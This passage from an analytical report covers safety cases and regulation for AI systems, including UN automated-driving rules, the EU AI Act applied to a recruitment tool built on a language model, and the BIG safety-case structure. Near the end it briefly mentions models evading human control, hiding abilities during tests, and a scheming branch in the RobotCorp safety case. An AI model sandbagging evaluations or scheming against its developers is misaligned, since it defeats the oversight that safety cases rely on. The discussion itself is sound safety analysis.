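If the rules had applied to Waymo's school-bus violations, the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin would have met neither of the thresholds described above, because it led to no injury and no towing. Unless it fell into another reportable category, the authority would have learned of it only if a periodic report on trends included it.

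Consumer Reports recommends that US reports state whether the car used remote assistance and how many miles the ADS drove. Information about remote assistance would have pointed investigators in Austin towards the organisation as well as the software. For this rule, the number of encounters with stopped buses is more useful than mileage, because a fleet can drive a million miles in July without encountering one.

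The UN groups have also recognised that remote help needs more work. A British paper from October 2026 distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the software drives. It suggests possible new requirements for how the ADS performs when expected support does not arrive. In Austin the support arrived but was wrong, so a requirement limited to missing support would not have helped.

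### Requirements that nobody has to check

The rules have traceability problems. A British paper from September 2026 compares the requirements in sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 with the assessment provisions in section 8. It finds requirements with no specific assessment, assessments with no corresponding requirement, and pairs whose wording differs. It sets out options for the UN: keep section 8, align or simplify it, move its contents elsewhere, or remove it.

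If a requirement has no matching assessment, one authority may examine it closely while another skips it. A manufacturer can also fail on a point that nobody told it to meet, if an assessment has no matching requirement.

The GTR also has some wrong cross-references. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed corrections from November 2026, including several for references in an annex whose paragraph numbers are two too high, apparently left over from the numbering of Regulation 185. A program could find most of these errors, but matching requirements to assessments is harder because someone has to understand both.

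A guidance document is meant to help authorities interpret the rules consistently. The World Forum had it on its agenda in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If nobody blocks Regulation 185, it will enter into force about two months before the guidance is final.

### What the rules ask of an AI model

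The rules are meant to be technology neutral, so they set requirements for what the vehicle does and how the manufacturer works. The manufacturer decides how accurate a pedestrian detector must be. This avoids prescribing one kind of neural network in law, but it means that only the manufacturer's safety case links the requirements for the vehicle to those for the model.

Japan has asked the drafting group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. The systems in Tempe and in the lane-centring study had separate parts for perception and control, so engineers could give each part its own requirement. With one model, there may be no separate detector to test. Japan also lists limited visibility into decisions and difficulty reproducing behaviour or finding the cause of an accident. A manufacturer that cannot find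 the cause will struggle to decide which part of its safety case to change, which would weaken the feedback from incidents.

Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss possible requirements specific to these systems and then amend the rules. The group's first meeting of the new phase starts on 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due in January 2029.

The Netherlands would put the new duties on the organisation instead. It proposes an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need special tests for AI products or have to re-approve model updates.

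That last advantage carries a risk, because if no authority reviews an update, finding conflicts between requirements depends on the manufacturer's own change impact analysis. Waymo's school-bus fault arose from such a conflict, which an update had introduced. An AI management system could require this analysis, but an auditor would have to check whether it finds such conflicts, not just whether the company has a procedure.

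The UK is also considering whether a supplier could get approval for an ADS separately from the vehicle that uses it. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every car model, but British officials expect that the requirements will be hard to split, that some suppliers will withhold information, and that legal responsibility will be unclear. Medical manufacturers and hospitals already have similar problems.

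### From a traffic rule to an object detector

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, the specification on AI safety in road vehicles, can fill in the level that the UN rules leave open. Hawkins's use case for the British Standards Institution applies it to object detection. It moves from a vehicle requirement to requirements on the AI and then to an assurance argument. The illustrative example below follows the same steps for a school bus, but its figures do not come from Hawkins.

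Paragraph 4.1.2.6 of the GTR requires the ADS to comply with traffic rules, which in Texas include stopping for a school bus that shows its stop signals. A car travelling at 60 km/h that takes half a second to process its images and apply the brakes, then slows at 3 m/s², needs about 55 metres to stop. Its engineers would therefore require the object detector to recognise an extended stop arm from at least that distance.

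The detector might have one requirement from each of the four kinds of source that ISO/PAS 8800 allows:

| Requirement on the detector | Kind of source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an extended stop arm from 55 metres | Allocated requirement | The car needs that distance to stop |
| Recognise it from the side as well as from behind | Critical scenario | A Waymo car met a stopped bus as it came out of a side street |
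| Keep reporting the bus while a passing van hides the arm | Possible cause of error | The software might conclude that the bus has folded its arm |
| Meet these requirements in daylight | Assumption | School buses run only in daylight |

In the assurance argument, test results on unseen images can support the claim that the detector meets these requirements. The claim that the requirements are the right ones depends on the reasons in the table. The last reason is poor because many school buses run before sunrise in winter, so a reviewer should reject the assumption and extend the requirement to darkness.

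Suppose the developers find that the detector reaches only 55 metres, and tell the vehicle's engineers. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², stopping from 60 km/h takes about 78 metres. The developers could try to extend the detector's range, or the engineers could limit the car to about 50 km/h in the rain so that it can stop within 55 metres. The speed limit would be a new system requirement caused by a weakness in the model, and it belongs in the UN safety case.

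Even a perfect detector would not have prevented the fault behind Waymo's recall, because the cars had already responded to the bus. The argument about the detector can therefore support only one branch of the vehicle's safety case, and another branch has to show that the planning software keeps the car still. The lane-centring figures show that a published derivation can also be wrong.

### Safety cases or fixed pass marks

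According to UNECE, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts this approach with a single "bright-line performance metric".

This choice makes sense because manufacturers can tune software to a published test, and a robotaxi in Phoenix faces different hazards from a truck on a German motorway. A test also cannot reveal an assumption about remote agents or school timetables unless its designers thought of it. SMIRK passed its whole-car tests because it started braking on time, even when the car hit a pedestrian at 58 km/h.

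The Alliance supports safety cases and supported the GTR's adoption, but it regards several central requirements as too vague or too absolute for US law. The draft requires that the ADS "shall not cause collisions" (4.1.2.1), and the Alliance argues that the text does not properly allow for collisions that are physically unavoidable. Traffic rules vary between states and often need judgement. Nobody has defined how to measure whether a driver is competent and careful.

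The Alliance would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers develop better measures. The phrase may suit US law, where it already has a legal meaning, but "unreasonable" is no easier to quantify than "careful".

The proposed guidance lets manufacturers choose how to compare an ADS with a human driver, and does not treat any one method as better. That choice could decide the result. Suppose all drivers in a city average four crashes per million miles, and sober, attentive drivers average two. An ADS that averages three is safer than the average driver but less safe than a sober, attentive one. A manufacturer that used the unadjusted average for all drivers could claim success, so the assessor has to examine the comparison as closely as the crash figures.

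Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria, but its main concern is who checks the safety case. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so it fears that safety cases there could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It asks that the regulator, independent experts or some equivalent evaluate them.

The Alliance opposes review before deployment in the US. It argues that NHTSA lacks the legal authority, that review would delay safer technology, and that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the GTR envisages. It would accept in-house reviewers if they are organisationally separate from the developers.

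If the Alliance is right about capacity, Regulation 185 is also a concern, because authorities would be approving vehicles based on arguments they cannot fully examine. The published cases suggest that outside readers are useful. SMIRK's documents are public, for example, so anyone can find the limit that was loosened in its test report. Manufacturers will want far fewer people to read their documents, and the Alliance asks for confidentiality agreements covering every reviewer.

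Its concern about lawsuits is harder to dismiss. US courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, so a frank list of weaknesses could become evidence against the company that wrote it. Lawyers may then press engineers to write less. SMIRK's industrial partners worried about liability even though their system ran only in a simulator.

Fixed pass marks would be most useful for behaviour that everyone agrees on and can test, such as staying stopped behind a school bus. Manufacturers should not be able to use a safety case to get a failing car approved, but they still need one for everything the test leaves out. The UN rules allow for part of this through confirmatory testing (6.3.3), but each country decides whether to do it, and the Alliance says the draft does not precisely define the scenarios.

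### The United States and China

The United States voted for the GTR but is also working on fixed performance standards. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency began a rulemaking in March 2026 that should lead to one or more federal standards for automated driving. US law requires such standards to be practicable and objective, with tests that manufacturers can use to show that their vehicles comply. A requirement to have a convincing safety case would be hard to write in that form. The Alliance suggests putting this requirement in a separate regulation on documents and reporting.

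NHTSA is also replacing its 2017 voluntary guidance. It plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter, with possible chapters on safety management systems, safety cases and remote assistance, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Voluntary guidance would not oblige anyone to have a safety management system, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called for mandatory ones, along with national data sharing, in a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026). The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) already provide for manufacturers to have safety management systems.

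China plans to apply national rules from July 2027. Its representative told the UN working party that these rules build on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions to fit China's system. A manufacturer that sells in all three markets may therefore be able to reuse much of its safety case, but it will still have to trace the same vehicle to three sets of requirements.

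## The EU AI Act, with separate duties for models, systems and companies

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sets separate duties for AI models, the systems that use them and the companies that build or run those systems. Separate duties make sense because the company that sells a system often did not train the model inside it. EASA's aviation proposal is partly a response to the Act.

Buying a model also reverses the order of work. The lane-centring team started with a hazard and derived the figures its model had to meet. A company that builds on a large language model starts with a finished model that also serves many other products. It then has to work out whether the model is good enough for its own product, even though much of the evidence belongs to someone else.

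### Who has which duties

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in a listed sensitive area, such as recruitment, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The provider puts a model or system on the market, and the deployer uses the system in its own work. The European Commission publishes the Act online, where the pages *Article 53*, *Article 17* and *Article 26* contain most of the duties for models and companies.

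| Level | Who has the duty | Articles | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider of a general-purpose model | 53 | Document the model; inform companies that build on it; publish a summary of the training content; have a copyright policy |
| Model | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 55 | Also test the model, including with deliberate attacks; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure |
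| System | Provider of a high-risk system | 9 to 15 | Manage risks; govern data; write technical documentation; keep logs; give deployers instructions; allow human oversight; achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security |
| Organisation | Provider of a high-risk system | 17 | Run a quality management system that covers modifications, security of supply and staff responsibilities |
| Organisation | Deployer of a high-risk system | 26 | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it; keep logs; tell the people affected |

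None of these articles sets a pass mark, so the builder of a high-risk system has to decide what accuracy is appropriate and defend its choice.

Article 55 covers only the most capable models and concerns large-scale harm, such as harm to public health or security. A model could pass every test of whether it helps people make weapons and still score women's job applications lower than men's.

Article 17 does not apply to companies that only provide models. The nearest equivalent for them is in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary code that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Under Commitment 8, providers of models with systemic risk assign four kinds of responsibility for that risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists them as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring,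 and assurance.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt from most of these duties until its design changes significantly. Model providers have had their own duties since August 2025.

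### How the Act joins the levels

Article 53 requires a model provider to give companies that build systems on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include evaluation results, which the provider must record but only has to give to the authorities if they ask.

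Under Article 25(4), the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply fully. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies covered, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*, so the duty now clearly applies to model providers.

However, the builder may have no contract with the model provider. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that many companies access a model through a cloud service and have a contract only with the cloud company. A system might also use a search engine while it runs, and the search company may not know that it supplies a high-risk system.

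Article 25 also determines when responsibility moves. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Articles 9 to 17, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The last of these could surprise an employer whose staff start using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, because the employer may become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The company that supplies the chatbot must then cooperate, and since the Omnibus this explicitly includes sharing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing, where relevant. But this duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that its chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. A line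 in the terms of use may be enough, and the employer would then have to meet the provider's duties without that help.

### A recruitment tool built on another company's model

Suppose a company builds a tool that reads CVs, scores each candidate against a job description and ranks them for a recruiter. The tool uses a language model over the internet, and the company does not train the model further. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, study this arrangement with compliance and software staff at a bank. They turn Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of technical documents into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for builders. The table adapts some of their examples and adds others.

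| Requirement (article) | What the builder can show alone | What it needs from the model provider | What the law entitles it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (9) | Whether a score changes when only the name on the CV changes | Known biases and failures | Enough information to understand the model's limitations |
| Data governance (10) | Where its test CVs came from and whom they represent | What the training data contained and how the provider checked them for bias | The type, origin and curation of the data; the public summary |
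| Technical documentation (11) | Its prompts, scoring rules and test results | How the model works and why its designers built it that way | The architecture and formats, but not the reasons |
| Logs (12) | Each CV, score and time | A reliable label for the model version behind each score | No specific right; the written agreement can cover it |
| Instructions (13) | Which languages and CV layouts it tested, with error rates | Uses for which the model is unsuitable | The intended tasks and acceptable use policies |
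| Human oversight (14) | Whether recruiters notice scoring errors planted in a trial | Why the model gave a particular score | No specific right; the written agreement can cover it |
| Accuracy, robustness and security (15) | Agreement with experienced recruiters; whether the same CV gets the same score twice | Evaluation results, known attacks and warning of updates | No specific right; the written agreement can cover it |

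The builder could ask for more information on any row, because Article 53 requires the provider to supply information that enables the builder to comply. The builder would have to show that it needs the information, and the provider could object that the information is a trade secret.

A builder can still learn a lot without seeing inside the model. Suppose it runs 1,000 typical CVs twice, changing only the candidate's name, and the shortlisting decision never changes. It can then be 95% confident that this change of name would affect fewer than about 0.3% of decisions. This would be stronger evidence about the effect of the name change than a general benchmark from the model provider, but it applies only to similar CVs and the version of the model tested.

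The data requirement has a larger gap. Punzi and colleagues apply Article 10 to the builder's test data, because the builder does not train a model. The model provider has to describe its training data, but Article 10 does not require it to make those data representative of job applicants. That is reasonable for a model with thousands of uses, but it leaves no company responsible for showing that the training data suit recruitment. The builder has to find any resulting bias through its own tests.

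A builder with access to an open model's weights can use more methods to examine which parts of a CV affect a score. But Article 53 exempts providers of free and open-source models from giving builders documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) has no such exemption for general-purpose models, so a builder that downloads an open model still needs a written agreement with its provider, which may not know that the builder is using it.

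The employer that buys the tool also depends on these answers. Article 26 requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and Article 86 can entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. A recruiter cannot give a useful explanation if they know only that the applicant scored 68.

### When the provider updates the model

Suppose the model provider releases a version that does better on every published benchmark. The recruitment tool shortlists anyone who scores at least 75. Under the old model, scores followed a bell curve with an average of 62 and a standard deviation of 10, so 9.7% of candidates were shortlisted. The new model gives the same scores, except that it marks translated CVs three points lower on average. Only 5.5% of those candidates are now shortlisted, although nobody has changed the tool's own code.

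If the high-risk duties already applied, several things should follow:

1. The model provider updates its documentation. If it has signed the Code, it also keeps the old documentation until ten years after the model's release.
2. The builder uses its Article 17 procedure for modifications to find out what depends on the model. This includes the threshold of 75, the fairness tests, the risk assessment and the error rates in the instructions.
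3. The builder decides whether the update is a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), this means a change that the original conformity assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the intended purpose.
4. If it is, the builder carries out a new conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.
5. The employer follows the revised instructions and monitors the results. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must stop using it and inform the builder and the authorities.

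All of this depends on the builder knowing about a model update. Article 53 requires current documentation, and the Code extends this to new versions, but the Code's transparency chapter sets no notice period for model changes. A builder that wants time to test has to negotiate it or pay for access to a fixed version. The provider may later withdraw that version, so the security-of-supply measures in Article 17 should include a plan for replacing the model.

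The third step is also difficult because the builder decides whether its own update is substantial, and classifying it that way creates work. Providers of recruitment tools also carry out their own conformity assessments, without an outside body. The builder could plan for updates in its first assessment, much as medical device manufacturers do in the FDA's change control plans, but it does not know what the next model will be like. It could specify only the tests that any new version must pass, but a test set without translated CVs would miss this fault.

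It is less clear who made the modification. Article 25 makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. Read literally, this might include a model provider whose update changes the recruitment tool. The more natural reading is that the builder chose to accept updates and remains responsible for them. Punzi and colleagues also treat the builder as responsible for compliance.

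The records needed to trace an individual decision may then be missing. Article 26 requires employers to keep logs for at least six months, while the Code's signatories keep old model documentation for ten years. If a candidate complains after eight months, the documentation for both versions should still exist, but the employer may have deleted the only record of which version scored the candidate.

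### Is the information enough?

Punzi and colleagues argue that the Act makes builders responsible for evidence without guaranteeing that they can get it, and that the Code does not fix this. The Code's documentation form supports their case. It marks each item for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or builders. Builders receive the number of parameters only as a range, although Annex XII lists it, and the reasons and assumptions behind the model's design go only to the authorities. A builder that does not know an assumption cannot check whether it holds for job applications.

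The European Commission's *Recital 101* calls for "proportionate transparency measures" because builders need a good understanding of the models they use. Under the Code, a builder can request further information it needs to comply with the Act, and a signatory must provide it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission's guidelines help companies work out whether they count as model providers and whether an exemption applies.

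The right to ask is more useful than the fixed list in Annex XII, because the builder can ask about its own use. But the right is limited by trade secret protection, and a provider that has not signed the Code has not accepted the deadline. The Act also allows the AI Office to recommend terms for the written agreements, which would help small builders with little bargaining power. Punzi and colleagues report that the office has not yet published any. Their criticism is based on the legal texts, not a survey of builders, so it shows that providers could withhold important information but not how often they do.

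Schnurr is more concerned that suppliers may refuse to supply high-risk systems, including medical ones, if the duty to share is vague or excessive. He warns against turning high-risk duties into general requirements for every supplier. His paper had support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells access to models, but the concern is reasonable because a model provider cannot prepare a separate safety argument for each of thousands of customers.

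Even if the supplier disclosed everything about the model, the builder would still have much of the work to do, because mathematics and programming tests, however detailed the results, are little help in predicting how the model will handle CVs. The builder of the recruitment tool would probably benefit more from access to run its own tests and a month's notice of updates than from a longer description of the model. Article 25(4) allows for both, provided the builder can get the supplier to agree.

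Other critics think that policy pays too little attention to whole systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, cites a finding that more than 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% the full system. It also repeats the criticism that the Act concentrates on general-purpose models rather than the systems built from them. That criticism is fair for general chatbots, for which the Act sets few system-level duties, but not for recruitment tools, because Articles 9 to 15 cover the whole system.

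*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that unclear definitions leave companies unsure where a model ends and a system begins, and so who has which duties. A model that customers reach over the internet may come with filters, hidden instructions and a search tool. If that package counts as a system, a company that changes the system's purpose could claim the test access and list of failure modes under the amended Article 25(2). If it counts only as a model, the company has to rely on Article 53 and its written agreement.

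### The harmonised standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards, which are meant to turn the Act's general wording into detailed requirements. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind for high-risk AI. The 2025 draft turned Article 17 into controls that companies can apply and audit, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public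 consultation*.

Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system from Article 9, but the standard on risk management is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), known as prEN 18228, went out to national members for comment in May 2026. The recruitment company can therefore use a harmonised standard to organise its work, but has none for deciding whether its fairness tests are adequate.

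CEN and CENELEC have tried to develop standards faster. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive response from national members can skip the final formal vote. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so companies may have to work with a standard with known faults that haven't been corrected. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 published standards from the committee and 35 under development.

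On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Rejected job applicants have an interest in this too, since the standards will influence which tests a recruitment company runs before it scores applicants.

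## The BIG argument, a proposal for one safety case across the levels

Under the EU AI Act, the model provider, the company that builds a recruitment tool and the employer that uses it each have their own duties and records, but none of them has to combine these into a single argument that the tool is safe. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for such an argument, from the question of whether people should accept an AI system at all down to the test results for its model.

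BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one joins ethical, social and technical claims so that readers can trace one to another. A grounded one starts from established ideas in safety engineering, such as hazards. Much of the structure comes from methods the University of York had already published.

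### Four arguments in one structure

Habli and colleagues draw the structure in Goal Structuring Notation as four modules, each a template for a separate argument:

- The ethical argument covers whether the system's benefits, risks and limits on people's choices are fair.
- The system argument covers whether the whole system is safe where people use it.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers a model trained for one task, and follows the six stages of AMLAS.
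- The general-purpose model argument covers a model that its developers built without a particular system in mind, such as a large language model.

The ethical argument is at the top, and one or more system arguments support it. An aviation service might need one system argument for its equipment on the ground and another for its equipment in the air. Model arguments of either kind support each system argument.

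The ethical argument uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Its overall case depends on a claim about justice, that everyone affected gets a fair share of the benefits, the remaining risk and the limits on autonomy. To support this claim, developers have to show that no group bears only risk and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities, and they have to justify any trade-offs.

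One example is a robot that helps people with limited movement to dress at home. A support team can make the robot safer by checking that it is working properly, but the user may be undressed at the time, so the developers have to justify how much the team can see. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into such requirements.

### How SACE argues that a whole system is safe

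The system argument is based on SACE, short for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments. The current edition is by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. It has eight stages:

1. Define what the system does on its own, and where.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios, including those that its own decisions could cause.
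3. Write a safe operating concept, which sets the rules and limits that prevent harm in those scenarios.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements.
5. Check that the design meets the requirements at each level of detail, which SACE calls a tier.
6. Look for hazardous failures that the design could introduce at each tier.
7. Plan for operation outside the intended conditions.
8. Verify the system.

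The top claim, G0, is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, one for operation within the intended conditions (G1) and one for operation outside them (G7). For a driverless ferry that cannot handle fog, G7 would require evidence that the ferry recognises fog and has a safe way to respond.

Engineers can support each requirement with evidence at its own tier (G8), through the design at the next tier down (G9), or both. Using both is safer. In SMIRK, tests on single images exposed the problem with the construction worker, but tests of the whole car did not.

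SACE also distinguishes a trace link from a satisfaction argument, because it says lower requirements must preserve the intent of those above them as well as being traceable to them. A black square on the diagram, called an assurance claim point, marks where engineers must add a separate argument for trusting that part. For example, the claim that the system's hazardous scenarios are under control (G3) has an assurance claim point on its list of scenarios, because an incomplete list would seriously weaken the claim.

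### Where the arguments join

Habli and colleagues mostly link whole modules. The table uses the labels in SACE and the BIG paper to attach those links to particular claims.

| From | To | What passes between them | Its role there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical argument | System argument | The definition of "sufficiently safe" (Cb) | Context for G0 |
| System argument | Ethical argument | G0 and the risk that remains | Support for the claims about harm and fairness |
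| System argument | Purpose-specific model argument | The safety requirements given to the model (from C4) | Context for the model's top claim |
| Purpose-specific model argument | System argument | The model meets those requirements (G3.1) | Support for G9 |
| General-purpose model argument | System argument, or purpose-specific model argument | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes (GPG1) | Support |

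The third row fills a gap in the wildfire and SMIRK safety cases, which rest on the assumption that the system requirements are right. The BIG structure requires a separate argument for these requirements, based on stages 2 to 4 of SACE.

The first two rows form a loop, because the ethical argument defines "sufficiently safe" and the finding that the system meets this definition then supports the ethical argument. People need to agree on the definition first, because the argument becomes circular if they adjust it after seeing the results. Hawkins and colleagues include a place in SACE for an argument that the definition is acceptable, but they assume that such a definition exists and leave the ethical and legal questions to other guidance.

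### General-purpose models

Engineers usually judge safety in a particular setting, such as a type of road, but the developer of a language model may not know where people will use it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call safety in a particular setting "downstream". They call the safety of the model itself "upstream", which includes whether it can evade human control or explain how to make bombs.

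For the upstream part, Habli and colleagues adapt a proposal by Clymer and colleagues. The developer must define which outcomes are unacceptable. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. These controls can include the model's own trustworthy behaviour or oversight by another AI system that people have reason to trust.

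Habli and colleagues point out that many "capabilities" depend partly on society. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon does harm only if somebody wants to make one and can get the materials. Other behaviours, such as hiding abilities during tests, are worrying in any setting. They want developers to show with high confidence that models do not behave this way, and to assess the risk of harm once they know the setting.

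This leaves ordinary mistakes, such as scoring translated CVs too low, to another part of the argument. The builder of a recruitment tool would therefore also need a purpose-specific argument. Under AMLAS, that argument should justify the training data, which a builder using a closed model cannot see.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) address this problem in *What's Your Context*. They build on the BIG argument to set out what engineers should consider when putting closed general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. This is an early use of the proposal, but not an independent one, because Habli co-wrote both papers.

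### A sepsis model from claim to evidence

The most complete chain among the BIG paper's examples concerns a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. The hazard is a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which is not one of the four that Festor and colleagues defined for the AI Clinician. A sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

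| Step | Content for the sepsis model | Does the paper provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical claim | Patients share the benefits and remaining risk fairly | Only as a general template |
| System claim (G0) | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its life | Only as a general template |
| Hazardous scenario | The model recommends a sudden change in dose | Yes |
| Requirement | Avoid changes of more than 0.75 µg per kg a minute between doses | Implied by the test |
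| Change to the model | Give it information about dose changes and penalise large ones | Yes |
| Evidence | Large changes fall from 35% of cases to 8% | Yes |

The developers added this term to the quantity that the model tries to minimise in training:

λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The term is zero until the change exceeds 0.75, then grows with the size of the change. The constant λ₂ sets the term's weight. The developers then compared dose choices for the same 2,160 cases. The original model made a large change in 756 cases, the retrained model in 170 and clinicians in 60.

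The link from the hazard to the training method is clear, and retraining evidently helped. But the retrained model still made large changes almost three times as often as clinicians did. Habli and colleagues correctly describe its behaviour as much closer to the clinicians', but the example includes no acceptable rate. Without one, nobody can tell whether 8% supports G0. Writing out the whole chain makes this omission easy to see.

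It also raises questions about the requirement. Two increases of 0.7 in a row would incur no penalty, although together they would raise the dose by 1.4. A patient whose blood pressure is collapsing may need a large increase at once, so penalising sudden changes could worsen the first of Festor and colleagues' hazards, low blood pressure left untreated. A reviewer would be more likely to notice this conflict if both hazards were on one list.

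### What the organisation has to do

The BIG structure has no separate module for the organisation, and working practices appear mainly as context for the system argument. In one example, an intensive care unit's procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before they give a drug by drip, but in an emergency they may start the drug and get the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first could delay urgent treatment. Habli and colleagues therefore recommend studying how staff actually work before automating anything.

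The ethical argument covers developers' own processes under transparency. For instance, a company has to explain why it chose its training data. Habli and colleagues also note that human oversight is weak if staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI.

The argument largely takes for granted what the organisation does after launch. G0 covers the system's whole operational life, but Hawkins and colleagues limit SACE to work done before deployment and exclude operational safety management. Uber's main organisational failures in Tempe were failures of operational safety management. A team using SACE for a test fleet could add a claim that supervisors check whether operators are watching the road, but would need guidance from elsewhere on how to support that claim.

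Habli and colleagues say that traceability provides a basis for accountability. Traceability can show which hazard led to a test, but accountability also requires a record of who accepted the remaining risk and who can withdraw the system. In the ethical argument, affected people or their representatives, such as regulators, may accept a trade-off. Someone at the company still has to act if it turns out worse than expected.

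In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) consider organisations especially important for the most capable models. They say that safety cases for such models concentrate too much on tests at deployment. Aircraft are safe to fly, they argue, because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they did not crash in tests. They also dispute the suggestion, which they attribute to Hilton and colleagues, that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems.

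### Does one structure help reviewers find broken links?

The structure should help most where two arguments use different definitions of the same thing. The wildfire team concluded that its model was unsuitable for towns, but the system requirement still covered them. In the BIG structure, the model's top claim applies only "in the defined environment". A reviewer could compare that environment with the one in the system argument and find the mismatch.

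The BIG argument would help less with errors inside a single box of the diagram. The lane-centring study gave a reason for every link, but some of the calculations behind those reasons were wrong, and putting the same reasons in a larger diagram would not correct the calculations. The BIG paper also has a small broken link, because its text calls the model's top claim G3.1 and its diagram labels the same claim G1.1.

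Habli and colleagues do not report a trial with reviewers. They illustrate different modules with different systems, so no example tests all the joins between modules, which are the main new part of the proposal. They call for case studies on real systems, and acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases in general work as a way to regulate. A fair test would plant errors in several complete safety cases and compare how many errors reviewers find with and without the BIG structure.

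### Reviewing the parts separately

Separate modules let specialists review what they know, but they can miss an assumption that the modules share. Suppose a sepsis model recommends a dangerous dose 1 time in 100, and a separate program fails to block such doses 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous dose gets through 1 time in 10,000. But suppose both use the same blood pressure sensor, and 1 reading in 1,000 is wrong in a way that makes both fail. Dangerous doses now get through at least ten times as often. Each reviewer could approve a correct figure for one part without noticing that both parts depend on the same sensor.

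Engineers following SACE should look for common causes throughout the safety process, but SACE covers only the system. The teams would also need a shared list of assumptions that covers the ethical and general-purpose arguments, and someone responsible for that list.

A separate review can also be too harsh. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case called RobotCorp. One branch concerns scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. The branch relies on the claim that a model cannot cause harm by scheming without stealth and an awareness of its own situation, but there is no proof that every route to harm requires both. Somebody who read only that branch would find a serious gap, but the full case makes up for it by going through the possible routes and adding controls.

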